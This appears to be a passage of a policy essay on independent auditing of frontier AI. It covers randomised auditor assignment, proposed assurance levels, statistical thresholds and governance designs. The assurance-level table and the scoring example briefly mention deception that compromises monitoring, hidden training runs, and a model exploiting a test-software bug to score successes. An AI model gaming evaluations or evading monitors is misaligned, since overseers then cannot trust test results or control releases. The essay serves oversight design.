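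Under the new system, the experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant couldn't reward them for a favorable result. Independent technicians measured the same pollutants again at some of the plants, without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing passing numbers rather than just measuring badly.

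Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the change in rules almost certainly caused the difference. It is harder to say which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four together. The regulator could also punish heavy polluters and even close them, which gave plants a reason to care about honest reports. More accurate audits might have done little to improve the air if nobody had been able to act on them.

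### Would this work for AI?

The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke but had a financial reason to lie about it. AI evaluators have a different problem when nobody knows how to measure the danger. A second team can check whether the first ran a test as described and followed its own scoring rules, but repeating a poor test can't confirm that the result predicts anything. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the test's settings.

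Random assignment also works less well in a small market. Suppose three organisations can competently test models for cyberattacks, and an official draws one at random for each developer every year. Over three years, a developer has a 78% chance of getting the same evaluator at least twice. Both sides would know they are likely to meet again, so a developer could still retaliate against a harsh evaluator. For biological weapons, there may be only one or two qualified organisations, which leaves hardly any choice to randomise.

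Paying evaluators from a common pool would help commercial ones more than METR, which depends on developers for access but not for money. To do for access what the Gujarat trial did for payment, the body that assigns evaluators would also have to guarantee it, so that developers couldn't withdraw it.

Random rechecks would probably transfer best to AI evaluation. Evaluators could keep their runs and scoring records, and a second team could repeat a random sample. The penalty for inaccuracy should cover false alarms as well as missed dangers. Repeating the trial itself would reveal little, because half a dozen leading developers are too few for a useful comparison between companies. A funder could instead randomly select individual tests, tell evaluators in advance that a second team might repeat some of them, and see whether the original results became more accurate.

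### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough an evaluation was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the paper. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Fathom, who might get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

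| Level | Time and access | What an audit could catch | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months; several versions of one system and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to the model's workings | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
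| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

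Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not think anyone could yet audit at the two highest levels, and they described their cost estimates as very uncertain. Still, the estimates suggest rechecks would be affordable. Repeating two of every ten AAL-1 audits would cost a public body $600,000 to $1.2 million.

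The levels would have helped in the PIP case, because a buyer who read "limited assurance: we would not detect deliberate fraud" would have had a much better idea of how far to trust TÜV Rheinland's certificate. An AI evaluator with four days and no internal documents could likewise report finding no problems without implying that the model has none.

However, a level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are terrible. People may forget this if companies advertise their levels. A regulator that required "AAL-2" for government contracts would give that label some of the commercial value that credit ratings had.

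A broader audit doesn't always produce a more certain answer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. An AAL-3 auditor has much more evidence than an AAL-1 auditor but also has to answer a harder question.

Brundage and colleagues also want each certificate to list the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and to expire automatically after an important change. AISI's changing results for Mythos Preview show the reason for this. However, Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no agreement on which changes are important. If every small update counted, auditors would spend nearly all their time on reassessments.

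### What should an assessment cover?

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) defines scrutiny as impartial when nobody limits what assessors may investigate or how they describe their findings. Taking no money from a developer isn't enough to meet this definition. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo doesn't meet it because the agreement limits the scope of the investigation.

In its September 2026 paper, the Center for Democracy and Technology says that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The last danger is greatest with licensed verifiers, because a certificate with legal effect can help a company defend itself against people it has harmed. According to Broadband Breakfast, the center also points out that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophes.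 An Illinois auditor, for example, could approve every part of a developer's safety framework while the developer's model wrongly denied thousands of people benefits.

Ho, Martin and Tagal start from these everyday uses and argue that American public law already lets the government demand much better evaluation, at least of the AI it buys and uses. One law requires agencies to set goals and measure results, another requires plans for evaluating important programmes, and procurement rules let agencies test a product before accepting it. Under these rules, officials can ask whether an AI system improves a service, which a test of the model alone can't establish.

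A randomised trial tested an AI assistant for staff who handle unemployment benefits in Colorado. Reviewers liked the tool, but the trial did not find that it saved them time compared with colleagues without it. An agency that had relied on satisfaction surveys would have bought the tool for a time saving that the trial did not find.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that agencies have used these laws badly. Homeland Security reported that its system for identifying suspicious travellers and cargo had exceeded every target. The targets included how often the system was running and the value of the drugs it helped to seize, but not how often it flagged innocent people. The Treasury employs over 100,000 people, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. A commission had recommended letting agencies reserve a small part of their programme budgets for evaluation, but Congress left that out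 of the law.

One proposal for giving evaluators independence and money is to create an "AI Evaluation Fund" and a permanent nonprofit like MDRC, which the Ford Foundation and federal agencies set up in the 1970s to run trials of social programmes. It also calls for lawmakers to ban contract terms that forbid testing. A law school nearly accepted such a term when it licensed an AI product, and got the term removed only through last-minute negotiations.

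This approach suits frequent, measurable effects. A benefits office handles enough claims for a trial to show what a tool does, but catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to measure this way. The government can also use purchasing to influence a developer without a licensing system, by declining to buy an untested product. Purchasing gives it less influence over a company that sells mostly to private customers, and none over the use of a model that people have already downloaded.

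### Safeguards for a finding that has force

If a finding can restrict a release, the developer and the public need protection from errors. Suppose a rule limits a model to vetted customers if it takes over a well-defended test network in at least 20% of attempts. An outside evaluator runs 40 attempts, and the model succeeds in nine, or 22.5%. In three of those nine, it exploits a bug in the test software that a real network wouldn't have. If those three count as failures, the rate is 15%, which is below the threshold.

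The developer can prepare for a published threshold, but the number alone doesn't settle this case. The rule also has to specify how to count successes that depend on a faulty test. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 38% if all nine successes count, and about 6% to 30% if only six do. With 40 attempts, two successes or fewer would put the whole interval below 20%, and 14 or more would put it all above. With three to 13 successes, the interval includes 20%. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to restrict a model in that range, and should do so before anyone knows which company will benefit.

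The evaluator should therefore report both rates, their intervals and the reason for disagreement. The decision-maker should publish her reasons, including why she counted the three runs as she did. If her only stated reason were "the model failed the test", neither the developer nor a court could tell whether she had noticed the bug.

Brundage and colleagues would give companies a formal way to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. In this case, the developer could show that the bug existed and publish its reply next to the report, but it couldn't make the evaluator replace "crossed the threshold" with "showed promising security skills". Disputes over access would go quickly to an independent mediator. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

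A second opinion helps most with the three disputed runs, because another team could repair the bug and test again. It helps less with random variation. To estimate a rate near 20% to within 2.5 percentage points, the teams would need about 1,000 attempts. If the second team got seven successes in 40, or 17.5%, the interval would be about 7% to 33%, and the result would still be in doubt. Somebody other than the developer should choose the second team, and both results should remain public, to keep developers from using second opinions to seek a more lenient result.

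All this takes time, so the rule needs a deadline and a default outcome if officials haven't decided by then. De Mooy proposes release as the default, which works only if the countdown starts once the testers have proper access. An automatic ban would reward officials for doing nothing. With either default, the rule could let officials extend the deadline once if they give a reason.

Liability rules affect what evaluators are willing to say. One commenter told NTIA that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. An auditor who feared a lawsuit would rather confirm that the company ran 40 attempts than judge whether the model is dangerous. It therefore seems better to hold evaluators liable for dishonesty and carelessness than for every danger they miss. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose legal protection for auditors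 who act in good faith and follow established practice.

### The borderline model under each design

If the developer decides, the model probably launches on time. The developer counts the three disputed runs as failures, announces a rate of 15% and says the model is below its threshold. The evaluator also publishes the 22.5% rate if its contract allows it. Customers may complain, but nobody can make the developer wait for a second test. If criminals later use the model to attack a hospital, it will be clear that the developer took the risk.

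A public authority could use the same evidence to keep the model from general sale. The official orders the second test, which gives seven successes in 40, and the result is still uncertain. If the published rule favours caution when results are uncertain, she restricts the model to vetted customers and gives her reasons. The developer can ask a court to check whether she followed the rule. If the model was harmless, small companies that needed it to defend their networks will have gone without it unnecessarily, and they can blame her and the government that wrote the rule. Under the opposite rule, she would have allowed general sale on the same evidence.

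A licensed verifier has to grant or refuse a certificate. Passing the model at 15% and failing it at 22.5% are equally defensible, so the outcome may depend less on the model than on whether the firm is more worried about losing the client or losing its licence over a missed danger. Responsibility is also harder to trace after an attack. The developer would point to its certificate, the verifier to a scoring rule that the licensing office had approved, and the office to the verifier's expert judgement. A legal presumption in the developer's favour would make the hospital's case even harder.

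An investigative body couldn't stop the launch either. But after the attack it could demand the developer's internal records and might discover that staff had seen the model use similar tricks against real software and had not told the evaluator. Its report would come too late to help the hospital, but it could lead a regulator to change the scoring rule, and the developer would have to explain in public why it had kept quiet.

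A government could combine these designs. A public authority could decide on releases that pose the few risks where a mistake would be irreversible, and leave other releases to developers. Its evaluators could be assigned and paid from a common pool. A separate investigative body could examine serious failures, including the authority's own. After the suspension of Fable 5, such a body could have demanded the evidence behind the Commerce Department's letter and told the public whether that evidence justified switching off the model.
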